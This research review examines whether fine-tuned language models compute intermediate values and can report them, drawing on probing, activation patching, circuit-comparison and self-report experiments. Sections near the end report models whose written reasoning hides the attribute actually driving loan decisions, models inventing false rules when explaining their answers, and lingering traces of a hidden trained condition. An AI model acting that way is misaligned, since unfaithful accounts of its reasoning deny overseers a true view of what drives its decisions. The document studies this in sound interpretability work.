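The same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave a very different result on arithmetic. Shalev Merin had it answer the problems involving A and B without writing any steps, and it got 76% of the test problems right. A standard probe read B with a score of up to 0.58 at the last prompt token and 0.74 just before the answer, which might suggest that the model computes B and then uses it.

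One test uses pairs of prompts such as "A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2" and "A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1", which both give A = 6. Suppose the model computes B and carries it forward. If we run it on the first prompt but replace its activations at every token between B's equation and the token just before the answer with those from the second, it should add the second prompt's B, 4, to the first prompt's 1 and answer 5, which is wrong for both prompts. Shalev Merin did this at every layer, on problems that the model answered correctly. The model gave the answer expected from this swap in 0.3% of 1,000 pairs that differed in the first digit of B's equation, and in 0.2% of 1,000 that differed in the second. Replacing the activations at the differing digit itself produced that answer in 90% and 88% of pairs, respectively.

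The model was evidently still reading the digits until about layer 23 of 28. It didn't pass B along on its own. With single digits, there are fewer than 4,000 combinations of three numbers and two signs, so the model may simply recall the answer to each. Shalev Merin notes that the late reading would fit such a lookup. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the partner's answer in about 8% of cases, so the model may weakly carry something, perhaps the finished answer. These results come from one model and one kind of problem.

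It is unclear whether Ouro-1.4B, a pretrained model that runs its layers up to four times, computes the intermediate. On word problems of the form a + b − c, the value a + b passed the operation test just before the answer's last digit. But it accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation, and replacing it changed the written digit in only 4% of pairs, against 0.3% for a random replacement. The model could also have computed a + b from an answer it already had, since a + b equals the answer plus c.

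### Training on answers may never find the intermediate

With larger numbers, memorising every combination stops being an option. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied the product of two four-digit numbers. Write aᵢ and bⱼ for the digits, counting from the units, and c_k for the digits of the product. Then

ĉ_k = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + r_(k−1)

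c_k = ĉ_k mod 10

r_k = ĉ_k divided by 10, rounded down

Here r is the carry and ĉ is a running sum that determines the current digit and the next carry. For 12 × 34, the running sum at the tens digit is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 0 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. In a four-digit problem, the middle digits depend on the products of many digit pairs.

The researchers trained two small transformers with the same two-layer design to multiply. They trained the first only on problems and answers. The second also saw written working at first, including partial products and running totals, but the researchers removed eight more tokens of it with each pass through the data until only the answers remained. By the end, both models had to give the product without writing any steps. The model trained only on answers got under 1% of products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct,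 while the other got 100% of products right.

A linear probe predicted the running sum with much smaller error in the successful network than in the failed one. The successful network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieved those needed for each digit of the product. In the failed network, the middle digits of the product didn't respond correctly to changes in the numbers being multiplied. That network learned the first two digits and the last, then the third, but never learned the other four.

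The network had enough capacity, since another network with the same design contained the solution, but training only on answers did not lead it to that solution. A version with 12 layers and 8 attention heads failed in the same way. When Bai and colleagues added a training signal that rewarded the network if a linear readout could recover the running sum, a two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. Training on the intermediate (z) made the target (y) learnable, which is the opposite direction of transfer from the one we are investigating.

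*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* calls the failed method "standard fine-tuning", but its network started from random weights. A pretrained model already has some arithmetic and might do better. The paper cites a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%, but does not examine its internals. It also attributes the failure to the difficulty of linking distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this and attributes the problem to writing the digits in a single row. When the digits are laid out in two dimensions, a model with 321 parameters and only local operations is enough. Under either explanation, the network that lacked the running sum also failed to get the answers right. A model that gets y right has overcome this obstacle, but it may or may not have computed z to do so.

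### A cheaper route

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a way to get the answer without computing the intermediate quantities. Each problem lists statements of the form "A is B", which act as one-way links, and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. The methodical solution is to find everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on, and these sets are the intermediate quantities.

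The researchers trained several versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on problems that take three to six links. The version that answers directly solved most of them, but its activations were almost unrelated to the sets. It relied largely on how many statements pointed to each candidate, because the right candidate tended to have fewer. When the researchers redirected one or two irrelevant links to reverse that pattern, without changing the correct path, accuracy fell sharply. They had tried to keep superficial cues out of the problems, but the procedure that generated the links, which they took from an earlier dataset, introduced this one.

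Two other versions fed their final activations back in as the next input six times before answering. They were also trained without written steps, but their activations did follow the expanding sets, and they did much better on problems of seven to twelve links. In one of them, the researchers replaced the activations from a problem with those from the same problem with two links swapped, and the answer often changed to match the swapped problem. So training on answers alone can produce intermediate values when the network has enough steps to compute them.

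Steps that build on one another seem to help. A version given six blank tokens to process before answering, with no feedback, used the same shortcut as the version that answered directly. Ye and colleagues found something similar with word problems, where a model with 16 narrow layers handled longer chains of reasoning than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many parameters.

### What to expect of a fine-tuned model

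None of these studies examined the internals of a model fine-tuned on a target quantity. The equation solver, the word-problem models, the multiplication networks, the link-following networks and the networks with the scrambled table all started from random weights. The Qwen, Mistral and Ouro models were pretrained and given worked examples in the prompt, with no further training. A fine-tuned model differs from both groups. It may already have the operation that a network trained from scratch fails to discover, but it may also have memorised sums or other shortcuts that such a network lacks.

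With that caution, a model is likely to compute an intermediate if the target can't be computed without the information it carries, if the network has enough successive layers to form the intermediate and then use it, and if no simpler cue gives the right answer on the training examples. For multiplication, training must also be able to find this computation in practice. These conditions don't cover every case, such as the unneeded dependencies in the word problems.

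The running example does well on all of them. The colour table is new in every prompt, so the model has to pick out the right row. Even if it has memorised that 17 and 5 go with 12, it still has to arrive at 12, or at something that selects the same row. Two lookups with a subtraction between them should also fit easily into a few dozen layers. A target such as the parity of the difference, or a + b − c, doesn't give the same assurance that the model computes the intermediate. But even in the running example, whatever selects the row need not be a number in the form the model uses to state numbers. It could just be a tendency to draw only on the row for 12 when producing the colour.

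## Does fine-tuning reuse computations the model already has?

Colour training may reuse the subtraction that a pretrained model already has, which would leave the difference in a form the model can state. It could also build a new computation that goes from the letters to the colour, and its intermediate value may be in a form that the rest of the network can't use.

Researchers try to tell these cases apart by comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Many of the circuits below consist of attention heads, units that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, has 1,024 attention heads.

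### The same heads, before and after

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave models prompts that listed the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with "Box F contains the". They tested LLaMA-7B and three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna-7B (on user-shared conversations), Goat-7B (on arithmetic, with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (on the same arithmetic, without LoRA). Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%.

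To find LLaMA-7B's circuit, the researchers used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. They paired each prompt with a scrambled one that had different boxes and objects, then sent a head's activations from the scrambled run down a single path. If p is the probability of the right object, the score for that path is

(p after patching − p before) / p before

The paths that matter most have the most negative scores. Among paths that lead directly to the output, those scores came from heads that attend to the correct object and retrieve it. The researchers then searched for the heads that feed into those heads, and kept working backwards until they had 90 heads in four groups. They dropped the heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72.

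They then tested the same 72 heads in all four models. They replaced the output of every other head with its average over many prompts, so that it carried no information about the current prompt. Faithfulness is the remaining accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Full model | 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
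| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Guessing would score 0.14, and random sets of 72 heads scored 0.01 at most. In Goat and FLoat, the old circuit alone did better than all of LLaMA-7B but didn't account for the entire gain. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in those two models, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72. So fine-tuning had improved the old circuit and also added to it.

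To find out where the gain came from, the researchers ran Goat and LLaMA on the same prompt and patched the outputs of some of Goat's heads into LLaMA. Patching only the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA to Goat's accuracy, and patching in FLoat's heads had the same effect. This result is more informative about reports than the overlap in heads, because patching could work only if LLaMA was able to use Goat's activations. Fine-tuning must therefore have left the information in them in nearly its old form.

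However, a model may not be able to put the old form into words. Prakash and colleagues found that the heads in the middle of the circuit mostly carry the position of the right object in the list. For example, suppose a prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first box. If we insert these heads' activations from another prompt, which asks about the third box in a different list, the model should answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt's list. The intermediate quantity is something like "third", which LLaMA may never have been able to report.

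### Machinery that exists before training

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a model already has the relevant machinery before it is trained on a task. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied what a model does when the prompt contradicts a fact it has memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways, including fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning, and DPO (a method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). In six of the resulting models, they switched off each of the 336 attention heads in turn to see which mattered most. Seven or eight of each model's top eight heads were also in the original model's top eight. None of these heads were in the top eight for a comparison task, recalling facts from memory.

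They had also computed a direction by taking the original model's average activations when it followed the prompt and subtracting its average when it followed its memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model reduced the rate at which it followed the prompt to 0.43, compared with 0.70 after subtracting a random direction of the same size. For a model fine-tuned on conflicting examples, the rates were 0.27 and 0.67. Part of the drop in the DPO model came from an increase in answers that matched neither the prompt nor the memory. Adding the direction to the original model, at a strength that passed the researchers' checks for side effects, recovered only 35% of the gain from DPO. The direction was evidently necessary for much of the trained behaviour, but training had changed other things too.

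Their starting model had already had instruction training, whereas *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) started from purely pretrained models. It studied hints such as "I think the answer is B", which can make a model change a right answer. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, the fine-tuned model followed hints about as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples, or more often. The researchers had already found eight attention heads responsible for this behavior in another model with the same pretraining. Resetting those heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers, while resetting random heads reversed 3% at most.

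They also copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for such heads (two of the four sets of weights in a head) into a trained model, which hardly changed how often it gave in. They conclude that training mostly changes when and how strongly the model uses the circuit. In the running example, colour training might similarly leave the subtraction unchanged and affect only whether the model subtracts on seeing "alpha, beta". This evidence is incomplete because the researchers did not copy other weights, and several tests failed criteria they had set in advance.

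### When the circuit changes

The models in those studies could already do the task to some extent. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks that the model did badly. Fine-tuning all the weights of Pythia-1.4B raised its accuracy from 18% to 79% on additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, and from 19% to 91% on least common multiples. The researchers treated each circuit as a set of components and the connections between them. Relative to their initial numbers, the connections changed two to three times as much as the components from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers call the result a new circuit, but it consists mostly of old components connected differently.

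One of their tasks has an intermediate quantity, such as 16 in (61 − 45) × 45 = 720. The pretrained model got 0.9% of such problems right, and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised this to 60–65%. The researchers merged the circuits for the two single steps and compared the result with the circuit for the whole problem. Of the 100 most important connections in each, 69 were the same. This suggests the two-step circuit reuses parts of the one-step circuits. But the two one-step circuits also shared 51 of their top 100 connections with each other, so much of the overlap may be connections used for arithmetic in general. Counting shared connections also can't show whether the network ever represents the intermediate value 16.

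Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found even larger changes. They tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B throughout fine-tuning and added up how much each connection's causal effect changed. The attention components changed far more than the MLPs, which process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Even on a task where the model was over 85% accurate from the start, fine-tuning replaced many of the most important components.

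This is hard to reconcile with the seven or eight heads out of eight that Gupta and Gupta found. The results differ partly because the measures do. A head can stay in the top eight while the strengths of its connections change, and a sum over all connections includes every such change. But the tasks, models and training also differed, so we shouldn't expect one answer for all fine-tuning.

Even a perfect overlap in heads would be weaker evidence of reuse than it appears. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different inputs to the same task within one model, with no fine-tuning in between. Median reuse was 78% or 89% for whole components, depending on the method, but only about 4% for single neurons. The same components can therefore take part in a task while using different neurons for different inputs. A more useful test for our question is whether one model's activations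 still work inside the other, as Goat's did in LLaMA.

### Facts that models can state but not combine

In one well-controlled experiment, models failed to reuse what they had learned. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They made 693 such pairs and put the two facts in each pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question combining both facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. They held back the combined questions for the other 243 pairs as a test.

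The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored no better than chance on the test questions. The two open-weight models gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question. So these models could state the intermediate, Hay, because they had learned it in training, but they couldn't use it to reach the target without writing out the steps.

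Hay might have appeared too late in the network, as Biran and colleagues found for some real bridge entities. To test this, the researchers trained the marriages into layers 0–12 of Llama and the birthplaces into layers 12–24, which should ensure that the model looks up the marriage first, but performance stayed close to chance.

They also trained Llama on the intermediate, using an auxiliary loss that rewarded it if its activations at layer 10, at the end of the words describing the spouse, either predicted "Hay" or resembled the vector that represents "Hay" as an input. The model learned to do this for the questions in its training data but not for new ones, and its test accuracy didn't improve. A similar signal had enabled Bai and colleagues' model to learn multiplication. One difference is that the running sum in multiplication follows the same rule for every pair of numbers, whereas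 each marriage is a separate fact, and a model can satisfy the loss by memorising which name goes with which question. The researchers also point out that their loss for Llama rewarded forming the intermediate but not using it.

Three changes to the set-up produced some correct answers without written steps:

- Training put both facts about a couple in the same document.
- The prompt contained both facts, along with those for ten other couples, and the model had no fine-tuning.
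- Fine-tuning supplied only the first fact, and the second was one the model knew from pretraining.

When both facts are in the same document, success doesn't show that the model uses the intermediate. As Balesni and colleagues suggest, the model may just learn to associate Russ with Showing. The case with both facts in the prompt is closer to the running example, where the prompt contains both tables and the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights.

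The best evidence of reuse comes from questions that combine a fine-tuned fact with one the model already knew. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked about the language's creator or release year without naming the language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of these questions correctly, compared with about 65% when the question named the language. The people were invented, so the model couldn't have memorised the combinations. At least some of the time, it must have applied a lookup learned in pretraining to a value learned in fine-tuning.

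### Upper layers that only produce the word

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because the bridge entity, Hay in this example, has two roles. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model a representation of Hay that produces the word "Hay" as output, but looking up Hay's birthplace requires Hay as an input.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, developed a more detailed version of this explanation. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 facts about invented entities. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only 95% also appeared in two-hop questions. The models eventually answered new two-hop questions even when the first fact came from the remaining 5%, but when the second fact did, accuracy stayed close to chance however long they were trained.

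The lower layers did not cause the failure, because the network had formed a representation of the bridge entity by layer 5. The researchers replaced this representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, this swap usually made the answer wrong. It did so less often as training continued, while accuracy on new questions rose. The network had come to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact the entity appeared in.

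The problem was in the upper layers. When the network answered a question about a single fact, the answer was already present at layer 5, and the mapping from there to the last layer was almost perfectly linear. Through training on single facts, the upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into an output. A two-hop question requires them to combine the bridge entity with the second relation, and they had learned to do this only for facts that had served as the second step in training. Training the upper layers further on the missing facts, presented as internal activations instead of words, improved results substantially.

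Zhang and colleagues' other remedy was to make the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that activations pass through the same layers twice. The second pass can then process the bridge entity like an ordinary input. Back-patching also gives a model a second pass, but without retraining. With shared weights, the similarity between the bridge entity's representation at layer 5 and the same entity's representation as an input at layer 1 rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. Accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and 84% when both did. On facts in ordinary language from Wikidata, a public database, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively.

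This failure is rather encouraging for reports. A network that can't get from Hay to Showing may still be able to output "Hay", since its upper layers learned to turn representations into words. Reporting z needs only that step, not another lookup. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, applying the final readout directly to the activations at layer 5 gave the bridge entity a high probability. But these networks had been trained to name the same entities in answer to single-fact questions. In the running example, colour training doesn't teach the model to output "12", so that ability would have to come from pretraining.

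### Changes away from the task

Fine-tuning on a narrow task also changes a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured this in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted this average into a prompt that makes a model output words for whatever the inserted activations represent. The output included "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers.

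The researchers also gave these results to an AI agent that tried to work out what each model had trained on. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The difference seems to be a form of overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When the researchers removed the difference, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the effect, but sometimes made it harder for the models to learn what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

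A constant shift, like any fixed vector, can't supply a z that varies with the prompt, but it could still distort a test of reports. A model biased towards colours might answer "green" when asked for a number, and one biased towards tables and arithmetic might guess "subtract" more often without having subtracted. The copy trained on shuffled colours would probably acquire much the same bias, which is another reason to compare the fine-tuned model with that copy as well as with the original model.

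Fine-tuning can also leave traces that do vary with the input. In *An experiment on hidden cognition*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to include the word "surprise" in an explanation if the user's details met a complicated condition. An employed man had to have a doctoral degree, an unemployed man had to be married, and two more rules applied to women. The condition is an intermediate quantity between the details and the response, and it is so arbitrary that the model can't have had a circuit for it before fine-tuning.

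Before training, the best probe was 74% accurate at telling whether the condition held, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this partly because the activations already contained simpler facts, such as the user's gender. After 100,000 training examples, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time, and probes at layer 13 were 100% accurate. The experimenter then trained the model to respond normally whether or not the condition held. About 200 examples removed the behaviour, but a probe was still about 90% accurate, and about 85% accurate after 10,000 examples.

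So some of what the model learned in training remained after the behaviour was gone. It is less clear that the model still computed the condition, because a probe could score 85% or 90% by detecting only parts of the rule, such as whether the user is an unemployed married man. The experimenter calls the result hard to interpret and the design weak. Using made-up details instead of gender and age would have given a cleaner baseline. A model that has stopped acting on a condition may also be no better at describing it than one that never learned it.

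### What reuse would mean for a report of z

If colour training uses the model's existing subtraction without changing it, the trained model should be able to report the 12, provided that the question can elicit it. But the original model could also have answered "12" if asked for the difference between alpha and beta, so transfer on that question would be zero. Reuse can produce transfer only where the original model lacked information about what to compute. The more completely training reuses existing computations, the more an experiment depends on questions that don't specify the operation.

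The model may also reuse only part of what it has. Completing "17 − 5 =" takes a subtraction and then a step that turns the result into a number word, and colour training needs only the subtraction. The fine-tuned model might therefore use the difference before it reaches the form used for words, as with the positions in LLaMA's list of boxes. Conversely, the model might be able to report the difference even if fine-tuning builds a new circuit and the circuit comparison shows little overlap, because the new connections could produce the difference in the form the model already uses for numbers.

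Patching activations between models could directly test whether fine-tuning changed the form of the value. We would take the activations that carry the difference in the colour-trained model, insert them into the original model while it answers a question about another number, and check whether it outputs "12". If it does, fine-tuning has kept the value in a form that the original model can output, even if the circuit has changed. If it doesn't, the form may have changed, or we may have inserted the value at the wrong layer. The test would therefore have to cover many combinations of layers, with random activations as a control.

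## When asked, do models fine-tuned on the target report the intermediate?

The running example comes from *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (Emil Ryd, LessWrong, February 2026), the experiment that bears most directly on this question. Its models learned to give the right answers but generally could not explain how they had reached them. In several other experiments, fine-tuned models did describe what they had learned, sometimes in numbers. Those experiments differ from Ryd's in more than one way, so the reason for the different results is not obvious.

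### Training models to answer without written steps

Ryd fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, on four tasks that they had to do without any written working:

- Increased Sort: put four to eight different whole numbers between 1 and 100 in ascending order.
- Subtracted Table Lookup: the task with Greek letters and colours.
- Chess: given a puzzle from the Lichess database, output only the first move of the solution.
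- Hot Square Capture: play an invented game on a 4×4 board. Each player has one piece, which moves one square at a time, and it can capture the other piece only when moving from a "hot" square (one that would be dark on a chessboard).

The table task is the most useful of these because it has three intermediate values that anyone can check, namely the two numbers that go with the letters and the difference between them. Ryd designed the task so that a model would have to compute these values. If a model's explanation left them out, the experimenter could be fairly confident that the explanation was wrong and that the model hadn't solved the problem another way. Ryd acknowledges that it is still an assumption that the models computed these values, because nobody examined their activations. But the models were tested on tables unlike those in training, which makes memorised shortcuts less likely.

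The results for the games are harder to interpret. A model may find a good chess move by recognising a pattern, without computing any particular intermediate value. In Hot Square Capture, the player to move can capture immediately in 48 of the 480 positions, so most training examples reveal the capture rule only indirectly.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which had access to the rules, graded the models' justifications of their answers. It also graded their separate explanations of the rules, except for chess.

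Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training, but on the two games the explanations did not improve to match. The models made up rules, for example that a move in Hot Square Capture is valid only if the square between the two pieces is hot. Llama's explanations of its chess moves were only partly legible, and gpt-oss-20b became less able to discuss chess at all. Both models could explain the sorting task, but not reliably, and they sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers as text, by length and then alphabetically.

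### Rules, explanations and the number 12

In the addition version of the table task, the untrained model guessed the rule about as often as the trained one stated it, which makes the failure on subtraction more convincing. The two versions differ only in the operation, so a model that had access to its own calculation should state "subtract" about as easily as "add", provided it had learned both tasks equally well. Instead, the models' success depended on how easy the rule was to guess. Ryd suspects the same of sorting, since ascending order is the first rule most people would suggest.

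Neither score measures accuracy on z, the difference for a particular prompt. A good justification of "green" would probably include the 12, but the judge graded the explanation as a whole, so a model that correctly named 12 without knowing where it came from could get a low grade. Answering the question about rules doesn't require a number. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on colours did not teach the models to state the rule, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have stated the number.

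The justification question came after the colour, so the model could have used the second table to work back from the colour to 12. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one, because the model failed even with that help.

Some of the poor explanations may reflect damage from training. After long training on chess, the models tended to answer any question about chess with a move. Ryd had mixed ordinary instruction data into the training to prevent this, and without it the models completely lost the ability to explain their moves. A model with this damage would fail to report an intermediate value even if the value was in the right form and place. Comparing with the copy trained on shuffled colours would help here too, because that copy should have similar damage without having learned the task.

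### Models that wrote out their reasoning during training

Both models also learned to play Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy. They could write anything before choosing a move, but the reasoning they wrote about the rules was incoherent or illegible. Before training, both had answered that they didn't know the game. Afterwards, Llama gave incorrect rules, while gpt-oss-20b still answered that it didn't know any.

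*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found something similar with a much simpler rule. The model assessed loan applications, writing out its reasoning before each recommendation. The training rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. It learned the rule in about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, mostly in a summary of the application, compared with 42.8% before training.

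The reasoning did change with the applicant's nationality. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, a 65-year-old administrator spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model dismissed this as a minor concern when he was Canadian and treated it as a sign of financial strain when he was American. The experimenters then took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, kept the reasoning, switched the nationality in the prompt and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, or 75% when the model could add to the old reasoning before deciding. So the written reasoning mostly determined the recommendation, even though it never mentioned the nationality that had influenced it.

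The experimenters did not ask the model directly which attribute it relied on, so the study measures only what it volunteers. If asked, it might have answered correctly. Its earlier training as a chat assistant may also have discouraged it from citing nationality, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the experimenters rewarded decisions based on other attributes, including some that a loan officer could reasonably consider, the model seldom cited most of those either. Training made it somewhat more likely to cite an attribute if citing it had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less likely if it had correlated with wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen text that the model already produces, and a model that never writes "because the applicant is Canadian" is never rewarded for it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward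 Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore trained models to acknowledge such influences before reinforcement learning began.

### Hidden facts that models can state

The best-known positive result comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which used models that are now old. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each contained a small clue to a hidden fact, then asked the models for that fact.

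For one task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name. In a typical training example, the model was given a function's name and the input 19 and had to output 6, because the function divides by 3 and rounds down. The model was then asked to define each function in Python, although its training contained no definitions. It succeeded with most functions but struggled with the more complex ones that both multiply and add. It also did well on functions such as x + 883, whose examples are unlikely to be common in ordinary text.

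Treutlein and colleagues anticipated the problem that affected the addition task. A model might sometimes answer "x + 14" regardless of its training, so they also measured how often it gave that answer when asked about the other functions. A model that picked at random among the 19 correct definitions would score about 5%. This is a stricter baseline than the untrained model, which often refused to answer.

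In another task, GPT-3.5 learned distances and directions from five disguised cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris, to known cities at least 2,000 km away. Its distance estimates for new cities in that range were off by 283 km on average. When asked which city a codename stood for, it was right 56% of the time. It also assigned an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. It could therefore both name the city and use its identity to answer questions unlike those in its fine-tuning.

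A third task is closer to the case of a target computed from intermediate quantities. The hidden values were variables equal to 0 or 1, and GPT-3.5 had to predict whether sums such as X2 + X3 + X1 were even or odd. It never saw the value of any individual variable. When asked for one, it gave the right value a probability of about 80% on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models probably learned these facts during fine-tuning, rather than working them out when asked by recalling training examples. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning, and did not let it write any reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on three, including cities and sums. A model that can't find the pattern in examples in its prompt is unlikely to find it in examples it has to remember.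 This fits Byrnes's argument, in a comment on *Connecting the Dots*, that each training step strengthens a link between the made-up name and a concept the model already has.

The names seem to help. In a version without them, each model trained on a mixture of two functions from a set of five. Every example showed three inputs and their outputs from one of the two functions, without identifying it. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but were poor at picking the right pair of functions from a list, though better than the baseline. This resembles the table task, where the model also gets the target right and the prompt doesn't name the rule.

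### Preferences reported as numbers

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for more precise reports. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. As in the later experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, random weights on the attributes determined the right choice. The weights here ranged from −100 to 100. The models were trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

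The researchers used the models' choices between new options to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to imagine making the choice but to state only how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
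| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

These are correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used after training on choices. The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation, because a model that hadn't trained on the choices could barely predict the weights. The second row shows clear transfer from choices to reports, but a correlation of about 0.5 means the reports accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights. Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, since 50 choices are too few to estimate five weights exactly.

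For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested whether this training improved reports of preferences that fine-tuning had not instilled. They had the models choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, without training them on those choices, and inferred the weights the models used. Training on reports for the original 100 characters raised the correlation between reported and actual weights for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

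So practice at reporting one set of preferences improved reports of another. The models may have become better at using information about their own choices, or only better at expressing it on a scale from −100 to 100. Common sense can also make the reports more accurate here, which it couldn't do with random weights, because a model's ordinary assumptions about cereal affect both its choices and its descriptions of them. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that learning to choose in a certain way may also have made the models tend to describe their choices correctly, without inspecting how they made them. They do not claim that the models introspect.

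The weights stay the same throughout training, as the functions and the cities do. Like Atkinson and colleagues' results, these reports don't show whether a model could state the total it computed for a particular flat.

### A quantity that changes with every question

A model's uncertainty about an answer varies from one prompt to the next. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) used this uncertainty to link a decision and a report in Llama-3.1-8B. In the decision task, called the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question itself or defer. In the report task, it states how confident it is. The researchers compared the stated confidence with the model's actual uncertainty over the possible answers, which they measured in a separate run where it just answered the question.

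In one experiment, fine-tuning on the Delegate Game improved the model's confidence reports, even though the only training labels were "answer" and "delegate". In this report's notation, training on the decision y made the model better at stating the uncertainty z behind it, which differs from prompt to prompt. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that a model fine-tuned on the target can report the intermediate.

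The researchers also found that, after training, activations at the point where the model reports its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty when answering directly. The directions for stated confidence and for certainty about an answer were aligned. When the researchers changed activations along these directions, the confidence reports changed but the accuracy of the answers stayed largely the same. The reports therefore depended on the model's internal activations, which comparing accuracy before and after training could not establish.

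This result may not carry over to the running example, for two reasons. First, Llama-3.1-8B could already report its confidence better than chance before fine-tuning, so training only had to strengthen an existing connection. The same may be true of the difference, since a pretrained model can state the result of a subtraction. Second, a model can estimate how hard a question is from its wording alone, and can get better at this during training without drawing on its own uncertainty. The changes to the activations make it less likely that this explains the whole effect, but it could still explain part of it.

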